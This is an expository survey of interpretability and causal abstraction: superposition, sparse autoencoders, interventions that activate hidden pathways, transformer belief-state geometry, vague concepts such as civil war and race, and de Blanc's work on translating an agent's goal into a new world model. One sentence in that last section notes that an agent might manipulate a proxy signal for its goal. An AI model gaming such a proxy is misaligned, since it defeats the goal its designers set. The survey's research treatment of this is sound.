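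Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how many features can be on at once before decoding fails. Their decoders add a fixed offset to each feature's projection and then apply a ReLU. Decoding succeeds when the result is positive for exactly the features that are on. With d dimensions and n features in suitable directions, almost every random pattern decodes correctly if the number of features on is well below d/log n, but a guarantee for every pattern holds only up to about √d. For 50 evenly spread features in 25 dimensions, their theorem guarantees correct decoding for every pattern of up to three features, though one of their examples decodes a pattern of six.

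τ may still exist when this decoder fails, although no decoder can separate two states that share a vector. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of decoders for k active features, the number of dimensions needed to decode every combination grows almost as k² with one linear map, but roughly as k with a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector.

### Superposition in trained networks

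*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they also appear in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe a quantitative test by Liu and colleagues (2025). In a toy model with strong superposition, loss falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width. Liu and colleagues found that loss in open-weight language models falls as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. They treated tokens as the features and examined the output layer, so the result supports superposition in that layer but doesn't identify what determines the loss in the rest of the network.

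Researchers usually look for superposed features with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct the vector. Geiger and colleagues note that the encoder would be a bijective translation if the reconstruction were perfect, but that in practice it never is.

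Even a perfect autoencoder would be a bijection only onto the lists that its encoder produces. In the three-feature example, "none on" and "all on" both produce the vector (0, 0), but the encoder can return only one list for it. The autoencoder returns the sparser list, "none on", which makes the mapping a function but gives the wrong list for an input with all three features on.

The function may not be unique either. According to Shi and colleagues, Cui and colleagues showed in 2025 that the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A high score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the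 features the network uses.

### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features is only useful if later layers can compute with them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues that detects every pair of on/off features that are on together. Each neuron receives a random subset of features and subtracts 1 from their total, so it becomes active only if at least two of them are on. For any two features, averaging the neurons that receive both shows whether both are on. Other pairs activate some of the same neurons, but this interference stays small if few features are on at once.

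Computing with features takes many more dimensions than storing them. Adler and Shavit showed in 2024 that a layer can store N sparse on/off features in about log N dimensions. But a network with a fixed number of layers and limited precision needs a width of at least about √(N log N) if it can be set to compute any chosen list of N pairs of these features.

These constructions use weights designed by hand, and evidence that training finds similar solutions is recent and disputed. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to a design accident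 that mixed a little of the other inputs into each target, and the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removed the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which penalises large errors more heavily. The network had served half the features and dropped the others under squared error, but now it spread the error almost evenly over all 100. Shi and colleagues report that each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern to the neurons of another, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested.

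This is good evidence that the patterns work as variables, even though no neuron belongs to a single feature. But the network computes its 100 outputs as linear combinations of 50 activations, so the outputs can't all vary independently. The description "apply a ReLU to each of 100 numbers" can therefore fit this network only on sparse inputs. Even on those, it is only approximate, because the network's outputs are about a fifth too small.

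### Sparse inputs and other sources of information

One can reply that only sparse inputs matter. Geiger and colleagues allow τ to be a partial function, so some low-level states need not correspond to any high-level state. A claim limited to sparse inputs can then be exactly true.

The effect of the limit depends on how sparse the inputs are. If at most one of the three features is on, natural activations lie on three rays, and τ is undefined in the rest of the plane. If two can be on, natural activations can lie anywhere in the plane. The limit then rules out one reading of each vector without ruling out any vectors, so the activations alone can't show that an input violated it. A claim that the network represents these features therefore has to specify which inputs it applies to.

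Another reply is that information missing from one vector may exist elsewhere in the network. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, processes text as a sequence of positions, and later positions can use information from earlier ones. If another position stored the total f₁ + f₂ + f₃, the two vectors together would determine all three strengths. A collision in one vector is therefore evidence against the claim that this vector contains the features, but not against the claim that the whole network does. However, the more of the network we count as its state, the less we learn from the existence of a function from that state to the features.

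### Activations that no input produces

Restricting τ to natural activations causes a problem when researchers intervene, because interventions can produce activations that no input does. Suppose natural inputs never have more than one of the three features on. Starting with feature 1 on, a researcher adds w₂ to the activations, which gives (0.5, 0.87). This could mean that features 1 and 2 are on, or that feature 3 has strength −1. No natural input produces this vector, so natural activations can't be used to decide between the two. If she also adds w₃, the vector becomes (0, 0). The high-level algorithm now has all three features on, but τ maps the vector to the state with none on. Measuring the vector's distance from natural activations would not reveal the error, because (0, 0) is also the natural activation when no features are on.

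In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that interventions often push a network's activations outside their natural range. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates eventually produces points outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured such shifts for sparse autoencoders, distributed alignment search, and a method that adds the average difference between two classes.

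Some of these shifts are harmless. Suppose two variables are correlated, and later layers use only the sign of the second. Replacing the second variable's value with one from another run may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change if the sign stays the same. One can then extend τ by reading the second variable from its sign.

Other shifts activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a layer passes four activations to three neurons:

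u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network outputs "class A" if any of the three is positive. Natural class A inputs give (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate u₁ and u₂ respectively. Natural class B inputs give (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the output changes to A as intended. But the only active neuron is u₃, which no natural input activates. The experiment seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, even though the neuron that changed the output plays no part in recognising natural class A inputs.

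Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by training the alignment to keep patched activations close to averages of natural activations that have the intended values. On an artificial task with two variables, this cut the patched activations' distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. They stress that smaller shifts do not rule out hidden pathways.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how to detect such pathways by planting them in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions and checked which successful ones failed when they switched the pathways off.

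Each detector's score is how often it ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Two common measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task with the pronouns "he" and "she", and never above 0.62 on any task. A better test keeps each later neuron within the range it has on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, and measures how much this weakens the decision. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

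Distributed alignment search was especially prone to finding the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. The search optimises the intervention's output, and a pathway that no natural input uses can produce the right output just as well.

In GPT-2 and Pythia models with nothing planted, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. Liu and Chen also tested Qwen2.5-7B on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. The search still found interventions that worked, however, and about 30% of them relied on neurons outside their natural range. Liu and Chen treat these as candidates because an unmodified model has no known answer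 to compare them with. The check can also miss pathways whose neurons all stay within their natural ranges.

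## Belief states: a transformer that tracks a process it cannot see

A third neuron would have removed the collisions in the three-feature example, but extra neurons do not help when the high-level variable is outside the network and the network's input does not determine it. This is usually the case when a network learns to predict a hidden Markov process. Such a process has a hidden state that changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only these symbols.

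### One update with numbers

Suppose a hidden switch starts up or down with equal probability. At each step it flips with probability 0.1. Whether or not it flips, it then prints a letter. If it is up, it prints A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. If it is down, these probabilities are reversed.

Someone who knows these rules can calculate from the letters how likely it is that the switch is up. If the first letter is A, Bayes' rule gives

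0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Before the second letter, the switch may flip, which changes the probability to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the second letter is also A, the probability becomes

0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.592/0.644 = 0.92.

If the second letter is B, it becomes 0.148/0.356 = 0.42. A distribution such as (0.92, 0.08) is called a belief state, although it describes what the letters imply about the switch and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

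Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the general rule as

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the old belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one after the symbol x. The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the denominator is the probability of x. For the switch, T⁽ᴬ⁾ has rows (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18). Multiplying (0.8, 0.2) by this matrix gives (0.592, 0.052), and dividing by the sum of these entries, 0.644, gives the result above.

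### Why no decoder can recover the hidden state

A transformer that reads AA has the same activations whether the switch is up or down, so no function τ of the activations can give the switch's position. The best decoder outputs "up" after AA and is wrong 8% of the time. Reading more letters never removes the error, because even after an endless run of A's the probability that the switch is up is only 96%.

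The relation is an extreme case of many-to-many because every sequence of letters is possible with the switch in either position. A set-valued map was informative for the queue, but here it gives {up, down} for every sequence. A stochastic map is more useful because it gives different probabilities for different sequences, such as 0.92 after AA and 0.42 after AB.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) measured the same limit on text closer to language. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight values controlled a small change to its activations at every token. The variable kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of two neighbours on a ring. An ideal observer who knew these rules and the exact token probabilities under each value identified the current value only 76.2% of the time,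 which is the best average accuracy any decoder can achieve from the text alone.

### Using the distribution as the high-level state

Each sequence of symbols leads to exactly one belief state, so if we take belief states as the high-level states, the correspondence is a function, as it was with the sets of queues. The next belief state depends only on the current one and the next symbol, so the high-level model is deterministic given the symbols.

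Computer scientists use a similar construction for nondeterministic automata, machines that may have several next states for the same symbol. They build a deterministic automaton whose states are sets, each containing every state the original machine could be in. Belief states replace these sets with probability distributions.

One of Shai and colleagues' examples shows the difference. A process repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and an observer starts at an unknown point in the pattern. We can name the process's three hidden states after what it emits next: "zero", "one" and "random".

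| Symbols seen | Possible states | Probabilities | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | zero, one, random | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ |
| 0 | zero, one | ⅓, ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 1 | zero, random | ⅓, ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | zero, one | ½, ½ | ½ |
| 0, 0 | one | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | random | 1 | ½ |
| 1, 1 | zero | 1 | 1 |

The sequences "0" and "1, 0" leave the same set of possible states but give different predictions, so the set alone omits information contained in the distribution over states. The observer is certain of the hidden state after at most three symbols, unlike an observer of the switch, who never becomes certain. From then on, the hidden state is a function of the symbols.

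The repaired high-level model can be much larger than the process. An automaton with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, but a process with n states can have infinitely many belief states. The switch, for example, has only two states, but each additional A in a run of A's produces a new probability, and so a new belief state.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, without mentioning hidden states, as any function of the past symbols that predicts the whole future as well as the past symbols themselves do. The complete list of past symbols satisfies this definition, so a network could have a belief state in this sense without summarising anything.

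### A different claim about the network

A network can represent the distribution over the switch's states without representing its actual state. Suppose an algorithm tracks the actual state, predicting A with probability 0.74 if the switch is up and 0.26 if it is down. An interchange intervention could test whether the network implements this algorithm by using two runs that both read AA, one with the switch up and the other with it down. Exchanging the switch states would change the algorithm's predictions, but copying activations between the runs changes nothing in the network because the activations are identical, so the network fails the test. An ideal network predicts A with probability 0.70 in both runs.

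If the high-level variable is the belief state, the test can succeed. Copying the relevant activations from a run on BB into a run on AA should change the belief from 0.92 to 0.08, and the predicted probability of A from 0.70 to 0.30. But we can no longer set the variable to "the switch is up". The nearest equivalent is the belief (1, 0), which no sequence of letters produces, so the intervention would need activations that no input produces.

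The distribution also depends on which hidden states the researcher chooses. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same symbols. For example, a researcher could split "up" into two states that behave identically, and the network's activations would determine a distribution over the resulting three states just as well. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal model.

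### Board games with full information

In Othello, chess or tic-tac-toe, the moves so far determine the position, though different orders of moves can lead to the same one. The belief state therefore gives one position probability 1, and an ordinary τ can map activations to positions. Shai and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier experiments found the board position in the activations of transformers trained on Othello moves.

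Their explanation assumes that the position determines the probabilities of all future moves. That is true if players choose moves by a fixed rule, but strong and weak chess players continue differently from the same position. The player's strength is a hidden state, and the moves are only evidence about it. So a single network trained on chess games may have a functional map for the position and at best a stochastic one for the player's rating.

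### A fractal in the activations

A function from activations to belief states exists whenever sequences with different belief states produce different activations. Even an untrained network will usually satisfy this, so the existence of the function is weak evidence. Shai and colleagues tested for something stronger, an affine map:

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the activation vector, b is the belief state, and linear regression chooses W and c. They took a from the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer of a transformer adds its output.

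Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits A, B or C. It keeps its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's most likely symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. A distribution over three states is a point in a triangle, and the belief states of Mess3 form a fractal there. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol. It had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Using the regression, they found a plane in the final layer where the activations formed the same fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

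The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also reproduced it on the other 80%. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs made the regression map every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting a flexible map to a known shape.

But this result does not distinguish belief states from predictions of the next symbol, because in Mess3 each is a linear function of the other. The same is true of the switch. If p is the probability that it is up, the next letter is A with probability 0.26 + 0.48p, so p can be calculated from the output of any network that gives the right probability for A.

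A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Its five hidden states give 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of these belief states closely matched the distances between the belief states themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not the distances between their next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that matters only for later bits. However, no single layer contained the full geometry. Shai and colleagues recovered it only by joining the activations of all layers, which gives the regression more coordinates.

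### How attention approximates the update

The exact calculation updates one belief state repeatedly, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 deal with this. They found that attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol:

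Pr(S) + Σₛ [Pr(S | zₛ) − Pr(S)],

where S is the current hidden state and zₛ is the symbol at position s.

For the switch, a letter n places back raises the probability of "up" by 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ if it is A and lowers it by the same amount if it is B. After AB the sum is 0.5 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.44, close to the exact 0.42. After AA it is 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, so a later step has to correct such values. In the trained networks, the activations after attention formed a different fractal, and the next part of the layer, which processes each position separately, reshaped it into the correct one.

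The theory also predicted how quickly attention to earlier symbols should fade. When hidden states alternate often enough, the corrections must change sign from one position to the next, but attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues confirmed that a network with one attention head did worse on such processes, and that adding a second head solved the problem. The final activations thus correspond to belief states, although the network does not compute them with the step-by-step update that defines them.

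### Several hidden processes at once

A distribution over many hidden variables needs many dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, so that every token encoded one symbol from each. A joint distribution over all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. If the processes are independent given the tokens, five separate distributions contain the same information in 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, whereas a representation of the joint distribution would have needed 135. Networks wide enough to hold the joint distribution gave similar results.

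They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. Keeping a separate distribution for each process now loses information. For example, if two switches are known to be in the same position, but not which position, separate 50% beliefs about each switch wrongly allow them to differ. Early in training, the networks' activations still occupied about ten dimensions. With more noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered the lost information. During the early stage, a map from activations to the separate distributions fits well, but a map to the exact joint distribution does not.

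*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two processes that respond to each other's outputs. An observer who sees all the outputs can still hold separate beliefs about each process. Hiding one process's outputs can make prediction harder, and in one example the belief state grew from 8 dimensions to about 22.

### Language models and ordinary text

These networks were trained only on the process they tracked. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six existing language models long prompts of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. After about 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Probes for shuffled or random belief states failed. For two of the four families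 of processes, the activations also contained information about the belief state that a linear map could not extract from the next-letter probabilities.

Jerpelea trained a new transformer on the documents with the planted variable. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.49 and identified the current value correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. Much of this performance does not depend on learning the ring, since a control network trained on text where the variable jumped to any other value with equal probability reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents.

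Ordinary text has no known hidden process to compare with a model's activations. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations form a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. If position within the shape represents a distribution, it should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one set of samples. Steering activations towards the corners gave scores that mostly overlapped with those of random groups, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

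### Whether networks use the belief states

A successful probe shows that activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. Shai and colleagues said in 2024 that they had not directly tested whether the network performs Bayesian updating. Later experiments changed the belief state inside the network and measured the effect on its predictions.

Ehrlich and colleagues replaced a small transformer's belief about one of two interacting processes. This moved the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way from their original values to those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. The method did not work well for some of the processes they tried.

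Balcells and colleagues fitted a map from belief states to activations and used it to insert a new belief at the last ten positions of a prompt. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's predictions matched the inserted belief about as well as its normal predictions match the true one. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. But inserting a belief usually also inserts its next-letter probabilities, which alone could explain the change in predictions. When the researchers changed only the part of the belief that leaves those probabilities the same, probes in later layers detected the change, but its effect on later predictions remains unresolved.

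A researcher could test this with the repeating pattern of 0, 1 and a random bit. After either of the sequences 10 and 01, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If that symbol is 1, the one after it is random following 10 but certainly 0 following 01. Swapping the two belief states should therefore leave the next prediction unchanged but alter the one after it. The researcher would also have to prevent later positions from recalculating the belief from the original symbols.

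Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, give reasons for caution. They could decode the belief state from the first three layers of Qwen-3-1.7B. But on processes that require long memory, replacing the whole activation vector at one position in those layers did not steer the prediction, while replacing it in later layers did. The early replacements may have failed only because later layers gathered the information again from other positions. In OLMo-2-1B, probes also recovered the belief state, but no replacement steered the output, and the model predicted these processes poorly.

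Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximate rules based on a limited number of recent symbols, rather than performing the exact step-by-step update. Such a rule can be hard to distinguish from exact updating. After four A's in a row, the probability that the switch is up is between 95% and 96%, whatever came before. But after ABAB, it can be anywhere from 21% to 48%, depending on the earlier letters. A network that uses only the last four letters must give the same prediction whenever those letters are ABAB, so testing it on endings like this with different earlier letters would distinguish the two explanations much better than a high average R² does.

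## Civil war and inflation: concepts with no fixed low-level definition

The belief state about the hidden switch has an exact value because Bayes' rule gives a probability after every sequence of letters. Many concepts in social science and everyday language have no comparable rule. Political scientists study the effects of civil war and economists study the causes of inflation, but no agreed rule classifies every detailed state of a society as "civil war" or "no civil war".

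Beckers argues that no stable τ exists for such concepts. His other examples include "being grateful", "acting like an idiot" and "game playing". All of them can be causes or effects, but the people who use these words have never decided how they relate to a microscopic description of the world. Social scientists often leave them vague on purpose. The missing map is therefore not just something researchers have yet to discover. In his example with the numbers 1 to 100, by contrast, τ was a function and only the high-level dynamics became nondeterministic.

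Suppose a low-level model records how many people die each year in fighting between a government and rebels. Everyone agrees that 10,000 deaths make a civil war and that zero deaths do not, but some researchers draw the line at 25 and others at 1,000. Each threshold k defines a function:

τₖ(deaths) = "civil war" if deaths ≥ k, otherwise "no civil war".

A year with 300 deaths is a civil war under one threshold but not under the other. Combining the answers gives a set-valued map, which assigns {civil war, no civil war} to 300 deaths. But this map isn't fixed either, because nobody has decided which thresholds are acceptable. Someone who accepts a threshold of 20, for example, would also count a year with 22 deaths as borderline. A stochastic map would require even more decisions, because it needs an exact probability for every number of deaths.

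Inflation has the same problem. A price index combines many price changes into one rate by giving each product a weight. If food prices rise by 10% and electronics prices fall by 5%, equal weights give inflation of 2.5%. Weights of 20% for food and 80% for electronics give a fall of 2%. Once a statistics office chooses the weights, its index is a function of prices, but the ordinary word "inflation" doesn't refer to any one index.

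### Vagueness, context and ignorance

Vagueness is only one reason why a researcher may have no function to use.

| Obstacle | Example | What would supply a function |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | A year with 300 deaths | A decision about how to use the word |
| Context outside the low-level model | A person whose race people classify differently in different countries | Adding the country and its customs to the low-level model |
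| Ignorance | A trained network whose variables nobody has identified | More research on the same network |

The test used for the earlier examples looks for two situations that share a low-level state but differ in the high-level variable. It detects missing context, as when the same person belongs to different racial categories in two countries. It doesn't detect vagueness, because two societies that are identical in every detail do not differ in whether they are at war, even if both are borderline cases. When a word is vague, its use fits many functions from low-level states to the high-level variable and doesn't select one of them.

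Some philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, because vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. On this view, τ exists for "civil war". Beckers assumes that this view is wrong.

Beckers also argues that the low-level details behind a variable often depend on circumstances outside the domain of interest. Pool balls move deterministically in principle, but people hardly ever need a model of pool that includes the exact processes. He likewise treats the pseudorandom number generator behind a language model's sampling as an implementation detail. In such cases he prefers to take the probabilistic high-level model at face value.

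A causal claim can be true even if one of its terms is vague. Suppose a third of all years have fewer than 25 deaths and economic growth of 3%, a third have 25 to 999 deaths and growth of 2%, and a third have at least 1,000 deaths and growth of −1%, and the fighting causes these differences in growth. If civil war means at least 25 deaths in a year, it reduces growth by 2.5 percentage points, from 3% to 0.5%. If it means at least 1,000 deaths, it reduces growth by 3.5 points, from 2.5% to −1%. "Civil war slows growth" is true under both definitions, although the size of the effect differs.

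If growth in the middle group were 8%, civil war would raise growth by half a point under the lower threshold and reduce it by 6.5 points under the higher one. The claim would then be neither definitely true nor definitely false. Beckers accepts such cases and cites the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's view that vague concepts make some counterfactual claims indeterminate.

### Race as an abstraction

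Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, are more optimistic about social concepts. They treat a person's race as a high-level variable. The low-level variables describe appearance, ancestry and social circumstances, which may include the person's name and education. A map, τ_SC, assigns a race to each combination of these variables' values.

Mossé and colleagues respond to an objection to the claim that race causes worse treatment. The objection is that if having a name like Jamal is part of what constitutes a person's race, one cannot set race and name separately, so they cannot both be variables in one causal model. Mossé and colleagues therefore place them in two models at different levels. They compare this to a bird that pecks at anything red. "It pecked because the object was red" and "it pecked because the object was crimson" can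 both be true, although nobody can change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson.

Mossé and colleagues' main application is a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. To interpret this as an effect of race, Mossé and colleagues match each résumé with the most common race among the people who could have that résumé. They note that one could instead match it with several races in proportion to their frequencies, which is a stochastic map.

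This choice can change the result. Suppose employers respond to 9% of Greg's résumés and 6% of Jamal's. Suppose also that 80% of the people with Greg's résumé are white and 20% are Black, and that these proportions are reversed for Jamal's. If the callback rate for each résumé is an average of a rate w for white applicants and a rate b for Black applicants, then

0.8w + 0.2b = 9% and 0.2w + 0.8b = 6%,

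so w = 10% and b = 5%. With the deterministic match, being white increases the callback rate by half, but with the stochastic match it doubles the rate.

Mossé and colleagues set aside the possibility that nobody could specify τ_SC even in principle, but acknowledge that much about it is open. Some theories of race include only appearance and ancestry, while others add social position or self-identification. The map can also depend on the population, because a name indicates race only if people associate it with a race.

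The choice is also partly normative. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer who had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The judges disagreed about whether sexual orientation should stay the same when sex changes, and more facts about the employee could not settle that.

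Even if τ_SC were settled, it could fail the consistency requirement. Changing the university on a résumé from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, may change the applicant's most likely race, as changing the name from Greg to Jamal does, but the two changes may affect callbacks differently. "Change the applicant's race" would then be as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to 200". Mossé and colleagues consider it an open and largely empirical question whether any plausible map is even approximately consistent across contexts.

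Beckers replies that their proposal depends on people having at least partly decided what the map is, and suggests combining a partial abstraction with some remaining vagueness. A partial τ, which *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) also allows, could leave out the borderline states, but the consistency requirement would then no longer cover them. Suppose fighting kills 2,000 people in one year, 300 in the next and nobody in the third. A partial map leaves the second year undefined, while a set-valued map gives two possible histories, in which the war ends after either the first or the second year. The set-valued map is therefore more useful for studying how civil wars end, because such studies depend on the borderline years.

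### Translating a goal into a new model

Courts and statistics offices can decide part of a map themselves, but an artificial agent that replaces its model of the world may have to work out a map from the old and new models alone. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is defined on the states of its old model. The goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a rule for deciding which states are good.

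Defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations would avoid the problem, because observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because we care about the world itself, and an agent might manipulate a signal that is only a proxy for the world.

His method applies to models with finitely many states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. A stochastic map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the average of U, the value function on old states, over that distribution.

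To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second stochastic map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should satisfy the following conditions as closely as possible, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one:

- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x;
- A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

The expression φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ means translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. This should give the same prediction as taking the action in the new model. De Blanc quantifies the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another, and searches for the maps that minimize the total divergence.

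In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the search. De Blanc gives the agent the goal of standing at the right end, and the last column adds a different goal for comparison.

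| New square | Old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly. The new middle square has no single counterpart because reversing the corridor leaves it in place but swaps every old square with another. A function that treats left and right alike therefore cannot match the middle square to any single old square. The stochastic map avoids an arbitrary choice by dividing the middle square almost equally between old squares 2 and 3.

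The value 0.496 measures how well the old description "third square" fits the new location. It doesn't measure the agent's uncertainty about where it is, since the agent may know that it is in the middle. But if the agent treats the value as an ordinary utility, it will be indifferent between standing in the middle and taking a gamble with a 49.6% chance of reaching square 4 and otherwise landing on a worthless square, a trade-off that the original goal didn't imply.

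The translation of the dynamics is also rough. A step to the right from the middle square leads to square 4. But if we translate the middle square into the old model, move right and translate back, we get square 4 with a probability of only 0.36 and the right end with a probability of about 0.50. The agent should therefore translate its goal and then plan in the new model. If it planned in the old model, it would expect to reach the right end in one step about half the time, although this always takes two steps.

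De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. Another problem is that minimising the mismatch always produces a best available translation, even if nothing in the new model resembles the old goal.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a translation by a function. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with a latent, a variable that they don't observe directly, but their latents may differ. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

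- **Mediation:** given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

If Λ is natural and Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, then Λ is a function of Bob's latent. In the exact case, redundancy implies that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Bob's latent therefore determines Λ.

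Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition.

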